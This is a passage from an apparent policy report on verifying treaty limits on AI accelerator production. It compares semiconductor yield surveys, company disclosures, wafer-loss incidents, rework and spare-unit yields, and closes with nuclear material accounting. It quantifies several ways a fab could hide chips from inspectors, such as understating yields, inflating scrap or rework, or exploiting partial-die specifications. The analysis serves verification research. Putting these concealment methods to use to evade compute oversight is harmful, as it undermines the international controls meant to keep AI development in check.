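An inspector with a full list of a plant's equipment and staff would still not know what yield to expect. Appleyard and colleagues summarise a statistical model of how quickly firms reduced defect densities. Densities fell faster when a firm had a dedicated development line, when that line was on the same site as the production plant, and when the two had identical equipment. Plants also learned faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments, although this affected progress on the other processes in the same building. Considerable differences between firms remained unexplained after the model allowed for such factors.

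Some of the remaining difference comes from how erratic a plant is. *The Impact of Process Noise on VLSI Process Improvement* (Bohn, 1995) uses detailed wafer-test data from five fabs to estimate process noise, the variability that obscures the results of engineers' experiments. Plants with little noise can learn faster, because their engineers can tell whether a change helped. A noisy plant may therefore improve slowly without any diversion, and its erratic output would also make a diversion harder to detect.

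The researchers disguised the companies to protect them. Appleyard and colleagues call the two firms in their case studies Supreme Technologies and Multiplex Electronics, and reveal little more than that one made memory and the other logic. This probably helped persuade managers to supply the data, but it means an inspector can learn only the range of performance from the published work, not the past record of a particular plant.

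### The Sematech survey of 2002–2003

Leachman and Neil Berglund carried out a second survey for International Sematech, a research consortium of chip makers. Five member companies, one in Asia, two in Europe and two in the United States, supplied yields and wafer maps for selected products. The researchers used the best-performing positions on the wafer to separate random from systematic losses. The table gives Leachman's results. Each process is named for the approximate size of its smallest features in nanometres, so newer processes have smaller numbers.

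| Company | Process | Die area (cm²) | Die yield | Share surviving systematic loss | Share surviving random loss | D0 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 nm | 0.75 | 57% | 70% | 82% | 0.27 |
| A | 250 nm | 0.109 | 84% | 87% | 97% | 0.29 |
| A | 350 nm | 0.388 | 71% | 80% | 89% | 0.31 |
| B | 130 nm | 0.65 | 43% | 83% | 52% | 1.01 |
| C | 350 nm | 0.177 | 88% | 89% | 98% | 0.11 |
| C | 350 nm | 0.076 | 93% | 94% | 99% | 0.19 |
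| D | 220 nm | 0.56 | 76% | 85% | 90% | 0.19 |
| D | 180 nm | 0.288 | 36% | 55% | 66% | 1.44 |
| E | 180 nm | 0.66 | 82% | 88% | 93% | 0.12 |
| E | 250 nm | 0.414 | 92% | 96% | 96% | 0.09 |
| E | 350 nm | 0.673 | 94% | 98% | 96% | 0.06 |

Defect densities range from 0.06 to 1.44 per square centimetre, a 24-fold difference. Part of this comes from the mixture of processes, some of which were probably much newer than others. But even among 250 nm processes, company A had about three times the defect density of company E.

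Nobody makes AI accelerators on these processes, but the gap shows that such a survey would do little to constrain a declaration. In the example of 10,000 wafers with 60 large dies each, a fab with company E's defect density of 0.09 would make about 292,000 good dies under the Poisson model. If it declared company A's 0.27, it would report 69,000 and hide three quarters of its output. The declared density would still match that of a real company using the same generation of technology.

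Systematic losses exceeded random ones in eight of the eleven rows of Leachman's table, though he writes that the only exception was one 350 nm process. The two were equal for company E's 250 nm chip. Random losses were slightly larger for company E's 350 nm chip and far larger for company B's 130 nm chip, where random defects killed almost half the dies.

Even if most honest losses at the surveyed fabs have a pattern, an inspector could not reasonably ask an accelerator fab to show one, or be suspicious if it blamed scattered defects for nearly everything. Random losses grow with die area, and the largest chip in the table is less than a tenth of an accelerator's size. Company E's 180 nm chip lost 12 percent of its dies to systematic causes and 7 percent to random ones. At the same defect density, random defects would kill 62 percent of dies measuring 8 square centimetres. An honest accelerator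 fab should therefore report mostly random losses, and evenly spread false rejects would be counted in the same category.

The survey also weakens the check on dies near the wafer's edge. Edge loss was the most common systematic problem, and the average yield of the whole wafer ranged from 85 to 99 percent of the yield in the middle. If the middle of the wafers in the example yields 44.9 percent, a fab with the smallest edge losses in the survey could claim to have the largest and hide about 38,000 good dies in a pattern of losses that engineers expect to see.

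Some of the losses companies recorded were not real. Survey participants described test needles that failed to touch the contacts, faulty testers and mistakes in test programs. Most of these left an obvious trace, such as a whole row of failures. Subtler errors arose when engineers wrote test programs early in development and the chips' actual timing turned out to be different, which made some working dies fail. An honest fab's rejects can therefore include good dies, so an inspector who retested a handful and found one that worked would not have proved cheating. The inspector would need to know how common false failures normally are, and the survey does not report a rate.

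Leachman recommends an itemised tally in which engineers estimate how many dies each known problem destroys. His example attributes 6 points of lost yield to wafer edges and 7 to bursts of defects from identified machines. Systematic problems, including these two, account for 21 points, and scattered defects account for another 23. The engineers subtract the total of 44 points from the actual loss to find how much is unexplained. An inspector could ask to see the same tally. A fab that had relabelled good dies as bad at random would have to invent defects in its inspection records to account for the loss.

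Honest fabs have unexplained losses too. The surveyed fabs inspected only a sample of wafers during production, some more thoroughly than others. Participants also found that supposedly identical sets of masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, gave different yields in the same fab even though every mask met its specification. Usually no particular type of failure explained the difference. An inspector would have to decide how much unexplained loss to accept, and at 60 large dies per wafer, each percentage point of yield equals 6,000 dies per 10,000 wafers.

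### How fast yields improve

A series of yield figures may be more informative than a single one, because yields improve as fabs gain experience. To compare how fast companies improved, Leachman and Berglund converted each company's results to a standard die of half a square centimetre and measured the percentage by which the remaining yield loss fell each month. At a rate of 4.4 percent, for instance, a fab losing half its output would lose 47.8 percent a month later.

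| Process | Slowest monthly fall in loss | Average | Fastest | Months from first wafer until a company cut losses to 50% | Months until a company cut losses to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1.5% | 4.4% | 7.7% | 16 | 55 |
| 250 nm | 2.0% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 22 | 61 |
| 180 nm | 2.1% | 6.5% | 12.0% | 24 | 36 |

Fitted learning rates at 250 nm differ by more than a factor of two. After two years, the slowest-learning fab would still have 62 percent of its original loss and the fastest only 31 percent. This spread makes it harder for an inspector to object when a declared yield stays flat. Leachman was nonetheless struck by how similar the learning curves looked, and he writes that the 250 nm data could almost have come from a single fab.

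The effect on large dies can be much greater. On a small die, losses are roughly proportional to defect density, so the rates in the table approximate the rate at which D0 falls. If a young process started with a D0 of 0.30 and improved at the 180 nm rates for a year, the slowest learner would then make about 93,000 good accelerator dies per 10,000 wafers, the average one 205,000 and the fastest 358,000. A fab that learned at the average rate but declared the slowest would hide more than half its output, and it could truthfully say that an honest company had once learned that slowly.

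The last two columns of the table record the best progress by any participant, so they would help an inspector who suspected a fab of exaggerating its yield. But a fab with hidden output would understate its yield, and the survey gives no lower limit for an honest fab's yield.

Yield norms also go out of date. When Leachman combined the Sematech results with data from the Berkeley study, he found that yields at the start of production fell sharply between the 500 nm and 180 nm generations, and that yields on mature processes fell with each generation. A treaty body that based its expectations on one generation would have set them too high for the next.

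Intel has reported a learning rate that sounds similar to Leachman's. HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength* quotes John Pitzer, who handles investor relations at Intel, as saying in November 2025 that yields on a new process improve by about 7 percent a month on average across the industry. He said that 18A, Intel's most advanced process in production at the time, was following that curve. In May 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, put 18A's rate at 7 to 8 percent a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026).

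Pitzer did not say what the 7 percent is a percentage of. If a chip starts with a yield of 30 percent and the yield itself grows by 7 percent a month, it reaches 45 percent after six months. If the remaining loss shrinks by 7 percent a month, as in Leachman's measure, the yield reaches 55 percent. If Pitzer meant 7 percentage points a month, it reaches 72 percent. At these yields, 10,000 wafers of accelerators would produce 270,000, 328,000 and 432,000 good dies. A treaty that referred to an industry-average learning rate would have to specify which measure it meant.

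### What TSMC and Intel disclose

No comparably detailed survey covers the processes now used to make AI chips. Public information on their yields comes from company presentations, remarks to investors and analysts' estimates.

TSMC used to be fairly open about defect densities. AnandTech's *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm*, from 2020, reports a figure of 0.09 per square centimetre for TSMC's N7 process, which the company had announced the year before. N7 had reached that level only three quarters after volume production began. In the example, that density gives a yield of 48.7 percent and about 292,000 good dies. AnandTech adds that anything below 0.5 is usually good, which may be true for small chips, but at 0.5 fewer than 2 percent of the accelerator dies would work.

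In 2025 TSMC presented defect-density curves for four process generations, from N7 to its newest, N2. Two quarters before mass production, N2 had a lower defect density than any of its predecessors at the same stage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes the shapes of the curves but gives no values, so an outsider can rank the processes but cannot calculate a yield for any of them.

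TSMC also said that defect densities fall faster when a process runs in larger volumes and makes a wider variety of products, because engineers find problems sooner. A treaty that capped chip production would reduce that experience, so honest fabs might learn more slowly than they did before the treaty, and a state could use this to excuse a low yield.

Intel has mostly described its progress relative to its own targets. In its second-quarter remarks, Intel (2026) told investors that 18A yields were ahead of expectations, which is informative only if those expectations are known. In September its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said that defects on the next process, 14A, were falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nm, which is more than a decade old. TrendForce (2026) reported the remark along with two cautions from Tom's Hardware. Intel's definition of a defect may have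 changed since 22 nm as inspection equipment has improved, and defect density does not translate directly into yield.

Outside estimates for 18A are hard to reconcile. TechSpot reports an estimate from the research firm BlueFin that 18A's defect density is probably near the lower end of the usual range for mature processes, which it gives as 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre. In July 2026, *AMD 也下單？* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news site TechNews, gave a yield of 85 percent. TechNews took the figure from another website, Wccftech, which attributed it to a research note from the investment bank KeyBanc that two internet users had passed on. Four months later, Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, reported a yield of 70 percent and treated it as a milestone.

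These figures could all be right if they refer to different chips. At a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, a die of 1.6 square centimetres yields about 85 percent and one of 3.6 square centimetres about 70 percent. If both yields refer to the same chip, the process described in November has more than twice the defect density of the one described in July. Unless the die area is also reported, a yield figure is consistent with a wide range of yields for a larger die.

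It is also unclear which dies count as good. Engineers distinguish functional yield, the share of dies that work at all, from parametric yield, the share that also meet the targets for speed and power. In March 2026 Zinsner said yields on 18A were very volatile, with some wafers far below others. Tom's Hardware could not tell which kind he meant, but thought parametric yield more likely. The difference matters for a treaty because slow dies are still usable.

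### Large AI dies and Huawei's Ascend

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are probably the most important case for an AI treaty, given China's growing domestic supply chain. SMIC makes Ascend dies without the most advanced lithography machines, which the Netherlands does not let China buy. It prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines, and each extra pass raises the chance of a fatal defect.

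There is little evidence on the resulting yield. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the main Ascend 910B die on two processes, roughly equivalent to 7 nm and 6 nm. On yield, it gives only a rumour that parametric yield was poor, especially for large dies. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that yields on SMIC's 5 nm process are as low as 20 percent. That is a lower limit for a newer process, and the paper does not give the die size.

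The defect density implied by the 20 percent yield depends on the die size. If the figure refers to an accelerator-sized die, the Poisson model gives 0.20 defects per square centimetre, at the upper end of BlueFin's range for mature processes. SMIC's manufacturing would then be respectable, and the low yield would be due to the size of the chip. If the figure refers to a die of 1 square centimetre, the defect density is 1.6, and hardly any accelerators would work.

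The table applies the published figures to the same 10,000 wafers, using the Poisson model. Defect clustering and spare cores would raise most of the results.

| Process and published figure | Basis | Yield on an 8 cm² die | Good dies per 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7, D0 of 0.09 | Company announcement, relayed by AnandTech | 48.7% | 292,000 |
| Mature process, D0 of 0.10 | BlueFin, relayed by TechSpot | 44.9% | 270,000 |
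| Mature process, D0 of 0.20 | BlueFin, relayed by TechSpot | 20.2% | 121,000 |
| Intel 18A, 85%, if for a 1 cm² die | KeyBanc note, relayed by TechNews | 27.2% | 163,000 |
| Intel 18A, 70%, if for a 1 cm² die | Press report by Shilov | 5.8% | 35,000 |
| SMIC 5 nm, 20%, if for an 8 cm² die | Estimate cited by the American Enterprise Institute | 20.0% | 120,000 |

Even within the range that BlueFin treats as normal, a fab with a D0 of 0.10 could hide about 148,000 of its 270,000 good dies by declaring a D0 of 0.20. No outside benchmark would contradict the declared figure.

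For Huawei, the hidden output could be larger still because the planned volumes are large. Fedasiuk and Torres report that the company aims to make 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. At 60 dies per wafer and a 20 percent yield, that would take about 133,000 wafers. If the true yield were 30 percent, the same wafers would produce an additional 800,000 working dies. Counting lithography machines would not show which yield is correct, because Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the machines Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 alone could support several million 7 nm-class wafer starts, many times the number needed at either yield.

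### Honest figures as a guide to dishonest ones

The Berkeley and Sematech researchers relied on what the companies told and showed them. That was reasonable, because the companies joined to learn how they compared with their competitors, and false numbers would have spoiled the comparison. Under a treaty, a company might gain tens of thousands of chips by reporting false numbers. The surveys therefore measure how much honest fabs differ and don't test whether anyone would notice a false report.

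The surveys probably also understate how widely yields vary among honest fabs. Only willing companies took part, and the Berkeley sample of memory makers did not include the earliest producers of the chips that Appleyard and colleagues studied. When Leachman plotted yield histories from 11 companies, the full set was too confusing to read, so he showed three or four representative companies for each generation. An inspector who used the published charts to define the normal range of yields would accuse some honest fabs.

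The surveys also cover small dies, and rounding errors in their yields grow when extended to large ones. Leachman gives a random yield of 96 percent for company E's 250 nm chip, which could be anything from 95.5 to 96.5 percent before rounding. That range is trivial for that chip, but for an 8 square centimetre die it becomes 41 to 50 percent, a difference of about 55,000 working dies per 10,000 wafers. A treaty body that wanted a useful benchmark would have to survey fabs that already make large dies, and only a few companies make them.

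Press and investor figures have the opposite bias. Intel has been trying to win outside customers for its fabs, so it has a strong reason to make its yields sound good. This could occasionally help an inspector, since a company that claimed high yields to customers and low yields to a treaty body would have to explain the difference. It would help much less with SMIC, because the yield estimates for its processes come from outsiders.

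Yield records from before anyone expected a treaty would be harder to dismiss, because nobody would have had a reason to falsify them for inspectors. But they would soon be out of date. At the average rate in the 180 nm survey, defect density falls by four fifths in two years. In that time, a fab whose D0 was 0.30 when the records ended would go from making 54,000 good accelerator dies per 10,000 wafers to 372,000.

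## Company reports of scrapped wafers, rework and partly working dies

Yield surveys describe ordinary production, and simple yield formulas leave out wafers lost in accidents, steps repeated after errors, and chips sold although they only partly work. An operator hiding chips could blame any of the three for missing output. How much they could hide this way depends on what evidence an honest loss leaves behind and whether anyone outside the fab has it.

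### Accidents that ruin wafers

Wafers spend about three months in a fab, so an accident can affect tens of thousands of unfinished wafers. In Business Today's *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop*, the consultant Pareekh Jain says that a wafer is often permanently ruined if the power fails or a process stops midway. An operator could invent an accident or, more easily, exaggerate a real one. It would record intact wafers as scrap, finish them and keep the chips.

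In January 2019 TSMC found that a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, had spoiled wafers on its 12 and 16 nm lines. TSMC (2019) traced the problem to an abnormally treated component in a supplier's resist, which created a foreign polymer. Engineers noticed only when the wafers' yield departed from normal. Some of the lost chips may have been AI accelerators, because press reports named Nvidia among the affected customers and its main accelerator at the time, the V100, was made on the 12 nm process, with a die of about 8 square centimetres. TSMC did not name any customers.

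TSMC's account of the loss changed within weeks. The Taiwanese financial news site cnyes reported that about ten days after the discovery, TSMC was still saying publicly that its revenue forecast for the quarter would hold. According to bit-tech's *TSMC warns of £426m hit from Fab 14B yield issue*, the company first estimated that the resist had affected 10,000 wafers and expected to save some of the chips on them. On 15 February it said that the incident would reduce first-quarter revenue by about $550 million and that it had decided to scrap more wafers than it had estimated, but it gave no new count. Notebookcheck's *TSMC reveals details on Fab 14B production incident, estimates considerable losses* reported that Chinese media put the total close to 30,000.

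Those counts are hard to reconcile with the revenue TSMC expected from replacing the scrapped wafers. It said that replacing them in the second quarter would bring in about $550 million, or $55,000 a wafer for 10,000 wafers and $18,000 a wafer for 30,000. A later estimate suggests that such wafers sell for far less. Chang and Lin's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* quotes an analyst's calculation that a one-week halt at a TSMC-led plant in Japan, which makes about 20,000 wafers a month on 28 to 12 nm processes, would cost $14 million, or about $3,000 a wafer. At that price, $550 million corresponds to roughly 180,000 wafers, and at twice that price to more than 90,000.

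The comparison is rough, because it applies a 2026 price from one plant to a 2019 loss at another, and TSMC's figure may include sales that the disruption merely delayed. But the company's accounts also suggest the higher count. TSMC booked a loss of NT$3.4 billion on the incident, around $110 million. That is about $1,200 per wafer if 90,000 were lost, a believable cost for partly finished wafers, and $11,000 per wafer if 10,000 were lost. Outsiders still cannot say whether the loss was 10,000 wafers or ten times as many, even though the accident was well publicised and the company had no evident reason to mislead anyone about the count.

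In February 2021 a snowstorm cut power and water in Texas, and the state ordered chip makers to stop work. The Korea Times (2021) quotes a Samsung vice president as saying that about 71,000 wafers "were affected" at the company's Austin plant, at a cost of 300 to 400 billion won. Kim's *Austin Plant Shutdown Damage Estimated at 300 to 400 Billion KRW*, a report of the same call, describes the wafers as "damaged". The two words could mean quite different things, because the plant was shut for nearly a month and the "affected" wafers may include some that Samsung never started. The cost comes to between $3,800 and $5,100 a wafer, which is another reason to doubt the press counts for 2019.

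TSMC has not published how many wafers it lost in either of the two recent large earthquakes. After the April 2024 earthquake it announced a loss of about NT$3 billion, and after the January 2025 earthquake TSMC (2025) said only that it had scrapped "a certain number of wafers" and expected to lose about NT$5.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* relays an estimate of up to 20,000 for the 2025 earthquake. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) relays much higher estimates from supply-chain sources: 25,000 to 30,000 damaged at Fab 18, which runs the 5 and 3 nm processes, and over 30,000 unusable at the older Fab 14.

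The table converts the wafer counts into accelerators, using the 60 large dies per wafer and the 44.9 percent Poisson yield from the earlier example. None of these fabs was making only accelerators, so the last two columns show what the wafers would have held if all of them had carried such dies.

| Event | Cost given by the company | Wafers reported | Large dies on those wafers | Good dies, if finished |
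|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, contaminated resist, 2019 | US$550m of first-quarter revenue | 10,000 to 30,000 | 0.6m to 1.8m | 270,000 to 809,000 |
| Samsung Austin, storm, 2021 | 300bn to 400bn won | 71,000 | 4.3m | 1.9m |
| TSMC, earthquake, April 2024 | NT$3bn after insurance | No count | | |
| TSMC, earthquake, January 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | NT$5.3bn after insurance | Up to 20,000 | 1.2m | 539,000 |
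| TSMC, earthquake, January 2025 (TrendForce) | NT$5.3bn after insurance | 55,000 to 60,000 | 3.3m to 3.6m | 1.5m to 1.6m |

These losses are small for TSMC. Its *2026 AGM Minutes* (2026) put shipments in 2025 at 15.0 million wafers, so 60,000 wafers is about a day and a half of output. But losses of this size could hide a serious treaty violation. Suppose a fab like Fab 18, running only accelerator wafers, lost 25,000 of them in an earthquake and declared 30,000. The extra 5,000 would stay within the range the press reported and would hold about 135,000 good dies, more than the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Baker assumes a serious violation would need.

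### Who outside the fab could confirm a loss

An invented accident would often lack a cause that outsiders could confirm. Seismometers record how strongly an earthquake shakes different places. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Taiwan's north-east coast in December 2025 reached intensity four in Hsinchu but only two to three in the southern science parks, where production continued, according to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025). A southern fab that blamed heavy losses on that earthquake would have been easy to doubt. Similarly, a grid operator would know about a power cut, and a chemical supplier about a bad batch.

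Some accidents happen entirely inside the company. In August 2018 a computer virus spread through TSMC's systems and machines, and TSMC recorded a loss of about NT$2.6 billion although it had recovered all the machines within three days. Outsiders would have had to rely largely on the company's account of which wafers the virus spoiled. Smaller incidents may not appear as separate items in the accounts. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC says it has occasionally suffered power outages, dips and surges, some of which interrupted operations, but gives no losses for them.

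If the accident is real, a publicly known cause does not help the inspector much, because the cause is the same whether the company exaggerates its losses or reports them honestly. The inspector then needs someone else who knows how many wafers the company scrapped.

After the 2019 contamination, TSMC worked out replacement deliveries with each affected customer. Those customers could have confirmed that their chips were late, but not that TSMC had scrapped the original wafers, because the delay would have been the same if TSMC had finished those wafers and sent the chips elsewhere. Purchases of blank wafers and chemicals would not distinguish the two cases either, since the fab has to buy materials for the replacements in both.

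Insurers are better placed to measure losses because they pay for them and have reason to check them, and their figures show how incomplete the companies' are. Chen and Lin, of the trade publication DIGITIMES, put TSMC's loss from the April 2024 earthquake at about $92 million after insurance. Insurance Insider's *Property market braced for $500mn Taiwanese semiconductor loss* reported that London insurers expected to pay a substantial part of a $500 million loss involving a large Taiwanese chip maker. In Dumaual (2024), an article for S&P Global, Johnny Chang of CTBC Business School estimates the insurance recoveries at NT$20 billion to NT$30 billion ($610 million to $920 million), assuming TSMC's deductible was 10 to 15 percent of the damage. The full loss may therefore have been six to ten times what TSMC reported, but it would include broken machinery and so would not show how many wafers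 were lost.

An insurer's claim file might help to check a company's report of scrapped wafers, but those files are private, and TSMC did not respond when Dumaual asked about its recoveries. An analyst at S&P Global Ratings said in the same article, more than a month after the earthquake, that she had not seen a material wave of claims in public information. For the 2025 earthquake, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re put insured losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, with no breakdown by company. An operator hiding chips could also avoid an insurer's questions by not claiming for the wafers it had kept, and only someone who could see the policy would find the missing claim odd.

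A partner with a right to part of the output may be the most useful source on a fab's losses. The American company Western Digital shared flash-memory fabs in Japan with Toshiba's memory business, now called Kioxia. In June 2019 the power failed for 13 minutes at their Yokkaichi site. AnandTech's *Western Digital* reports that the company lost up to $339 million and about six exabytes of flash, roughly half its normal supply for a quarter. In 2022, when a contaminated material disrupted two of the joint sites, Western Digital announced a loss of at least 6.5 exabytes. These fabs make flash memory, which does not go into the HBM stacks on an accelerator. A foreign partner in a logic or HBM fab would have the same interest in an accurate count, but a state planning to cheat would be unlikely to invite such a partner.

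Machine activity provides a different kind of evidence, because an unfinished wafer falsely recorded as scrap still has to be completed on equipment that inspectors may be monitoring. If the 5,000 wafers in the earthquake example were spread evenly along the line, each would need half its processing on average, so finishing them would take as much machine work as making 2,500 wafers from scratch. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month does that much work in about two days. Engineers recalibrate machines and run test wafers after an earthquake, so two days of unexplained work could be hard to detect. The operator could reduce the extra work further by choosing wafers that were almost finished.

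Even an honest company may take weeks to learn how many of its wafers are usable. In October 2026 a gas cylinder exploded during unloading at Intel's Fab 28 in Israel, killing two people and closing the plant for about two weeks. The Straits Times' *Intel shares drop 21% on Israel factory blast, PC weakness* reports an expected revenue loss of about $600 million over two quarters. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* reports that Intel has not said how many wafers were damaged. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* quotes the chief financial officer, David Zinsner, as saying that the company is trying to assess "what is usable and what is not usable" among the wafers on the line. Intel's engineers make that judgement themselves, and an outsider would have to examine the same wafers to dispute it.

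Inspectors might instead estimate a loss from how long a plant stood idle, but they would need to know how busy it had been. The TSMC-led plant in Japan has a planned capacity of 55,000 wafers a month and makes about 20,000, according to Chang and Lin. A week's closure would reduce output by about 4,600 wafers, but an inspector who worked from the planned capacity would accept a claim of 12,700.

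### Rework

The 2019 contamination did so much damage partly because nobody noticed it in time. In lithography, machines coat the wafer with resist, expose it through a mask and develop the pattern. Operators then check the width of the lines and their alignment with the layer below. If either is wrong, they can strip the resist with a solvent or an oxygen plasma and coat the wafer again. Once etching has cut the pattern into the film underneath, stripping the resist no longer helps. TSMC said it had strengthened inspection on the production line after the incident, which should let engineers catch more problems while rework is still possible.

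Rework makes no chips by itself, although it saves wafers that would otherwise become scrap. Its extra passes also use machine time and resist, which distorts estimates of output based on either. If r is the share of lithography passes that fail the check, and repeats fail as often as first attempts, then

passes = wafers × planned passes per wafer / (1 − r)

Fabs rarely publish their rework rates, so the rates here are illustrative. Suppose each wafer needs 80 lithography passes, not counting rework, and an inspector's instruments count 824,700 passes in total. If the fab declares a rework rate of 3 percent, the inspector calculates that it processed 10,000 wafers. If the true rate is 1 percent, it processed about 206 more, enough for about 5,600 good accelerator dies. If the fab declared 5 percent when the true rate was 1 percent, it could hide 421 wafers for every 10,000 it declared, or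 about 11,400 good dies.

A false rework rate would not match the counts from other machines, because the 206 undeclared wafers also need etching. But they would add only about 2 percent to the etching machines' work. An instrument on those machines would have to be accurate enough to detect so small an excess, and the operator could attribute it to test wafers, which fabs also etch. Estimates based on resist purchases are even less precise, because fabs also use resist on test wafers, flush some through the pipes, discard expired bottles and may throw away a whole batch after contamination.

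An operator could hide more production by overstating the number of planned passes than by overstating the rework rate. A fab that prints its finest layers in several passes, as SMIC does, could exaggerate how many it needs. If each wafer really needs 80 passes and the operator declares 90, the same machine time covers 12.5 percent more wafers than the inspector calculates. On 10,000 declared wafers that is 1,250 extra, or about 33,700 good dies. Finished chips provide a check on the declared number, because an analyst who cuts one open can count its layers and can often tell which ones took several passes.

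Rework rates also help to test scrap records. At a rework rate of 3 percent per pass and 80 lithography passes, 91 percent of wafers need at least one repeat. At 1 percent, more than half do. Because rework is routine, an inspector should question any large group of wafers recorded as scrapped for a lithography error found before etching. Operators would normally have stripped and reprinted them.

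### Dies that partly work

The yield figures so far do not account for the spare processing units on accelerator dies. The H100 die has 144 processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Nvidia sells the fastest version with 132 enabled and a lower-power version with 114. The die also has connections for six HBM stacks, of which the standard product uses five. During testing, the manufacturer finds the faulty units and permanently disables them, along with enough working ones to give every chip of a grade the same number of enabled units.

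Spare units change the yield a great deal. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 144 units cover 60 percent of an accelerator die and that any defect in the other 40 percent kills it. At the earlier defect density of 0.10, an average die has 0.48 defects in its processing units and 0.32 in the rest of the die. The chance of having no defects outside the units is exp(−0.32), or 72.6 percent. How many of those dies pass depends on how many working units the specification requires.

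| Working units required, out of 144 | Dies that pass | Good dies per 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 44.9% | 270,000 |
| 143 | 66.5% | 399,000 |
| 142 | 71.7% | 430,000 |
| 132 | 72.6% | 436,000 |

Allowing a single faulty unit adds 129,000 dies. If an inspector expected the Poisson yield of 44.9 percent, a fab could declare that yield without raising suspicion and keep another 166,000 dies good enough to sell as the top grade. That is eight times what the fab could hide by declaring a defect density of 0.11 instead of 0.10.

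In this model, two or three spare units recover nearly all the yield that any number of spares could, and the H100 has twelve. Some of the other spares are probably there for clustered defects, which can disable several units on one die. Others let the manufacturer switch off units that work but run too slowly or draw too much power. The model leaves out both effects, so it is little help in estimating how many dies need the lower grade. The lower grade may also exist partly because some customers want a cheaper chip.

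Under the 132-unit rule, about 164,000 dies are still rejects, nearly all because of damage outside the processing units. Some of these dies would be usable if the specification also allowed one of the six memory connections to fail. If the connections take up a tenth of the die, this would raise the yield to about 78 percent, adding 35,000 usable dies. These additional chips would have five working connections, as many as a standard H100 uses.

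Manufacturers also reject dies in which nothing is broken. If a tenth of the dies that pass the 132-unit test draw too much power for the product's cooling, the company discards about 44,000 more dies per 10,000 wafers. An owner willing to run them at a lower clock speed could use many of them. AI developers already spread their work across thousands of chips, so weaker ones are more an inconvenience than an obstacle. An accelerator with 100 working units has about three quarters as many as an H100, so four of them have slightly more units than three H100s. The hidden data centre would need more memory stacks, power and networking for the same amount of computing.

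None of this requires a false entry in the records, so an inspector would have to look at how the company's test changed over time. A power limit that became stricter soon after a treaty took effect, with no matching change in the product, would need explaining, as would a new accelerator whose specification allowed fewer faulty units than its predecessor's. Companies also change specifications for ordinary reasons, though. When demand is weak, they can sell only the better dies. A treaty that capped the number of chips sold would give every manufacturer a reason to do the same, because it would want each chip under the cap to be as powerful as possible.

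An honest company's standard for a usable chip can be much stricter than a secret buyer's. TSMC at first expected to save some chips from the wafers it contaminated in 2019, but then scrapped more wafers to protect the quality of what it delivered. Its customers were paying for chips that would run for years. A government short of accelerators might have finished those wafers, tested every die and installed the ones that worked, accepting that some would fail early.

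## The accounting record of nuclear fuel plants

An inspector who receives a chip factory's scrap report has to decide how large an unexplained loss to accept. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same decision since the 1970s, and several of their disputes with plant operators are on the public record. Reprocessing plants, which chop up spent reactor fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and separate out the plutonium, are among the hardest to check. For most of the process the plutonium is in liquid form in tanks and pipes, so inspectors have to measure it instead of counting it.

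The IAEA judges a loss of nuclear material against the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which inspectors cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. *Unsafeguardable*, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, gives this amount as 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency aims to detect the removal of that much plutonium within one month if it is separated and within three months if it is still in spent fuel.

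### How measurement errors combine

THORP, a British reprocessing plant that ran from 1994 to 2018, measured its incoming plutonium in two large tanks. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) describes the procedure. Operators stirred the solution, took a sample for the laboratory, and weighed the whole tank, which hung from sensors outside the radiation shielding. They calculated the volume from the weight and density, then multiplied it by the concentration measured in the laboratory to get the amount of plutonium.

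When two measurements are multiplied, their independent percentage errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the volume is uncertain by 0.3 percent and the concentration by 0.4 percent, the plutonium figure is uncertain by √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5 percent. A full tank at THORP would have held roughly 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium, and 0.5 percent of 40 kilograms is 0.2 kilograms.

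Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, measured in 200 tanks of 40 kilograms, with an error of 0.5 percent, or 0.2 kilograms, per tank. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the total is 0.2 × √200, or about 2.8 kilograms. But if the weighing sensors are badly calibrated, or the laboratory's reference sample is slightly wrong, every reading is off in the same direction, and a shared error of 0.5 percent puts the total out by 40 kilograms. Errors in a chip factory's assumed defect density add up in the same way, because they affect every wafer.

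The operator also has to measure what leaves the plant and what is in stock at the start and end of the period. If all these errors are independent of one another, the variance of MUF is their sum:

σ²(MUF) = n(rm)² + (snm)² + σ²(products) + σ²(opening stock) + σ²(closing stock)

Here n is the number of tanks, m the plutonium in each, r the independent error per tank and s the error that all tanks share. The table uses invented but plausible error rates for two throughputs. The detectable loss is 3.29 sigma-MUF, the same threshold as in the chip examples.

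| Source of error | 1 tonne of plutonium | 8 tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Input tanks, independent errors of 0.5% | 1.0 kg | 2.8 kg |
| Input tanks, shared error of 0.5% | 5.0 kg | 40.0 kg |
| Products, shared error of 0.2% | 2.0 kg | 16.0 kg |
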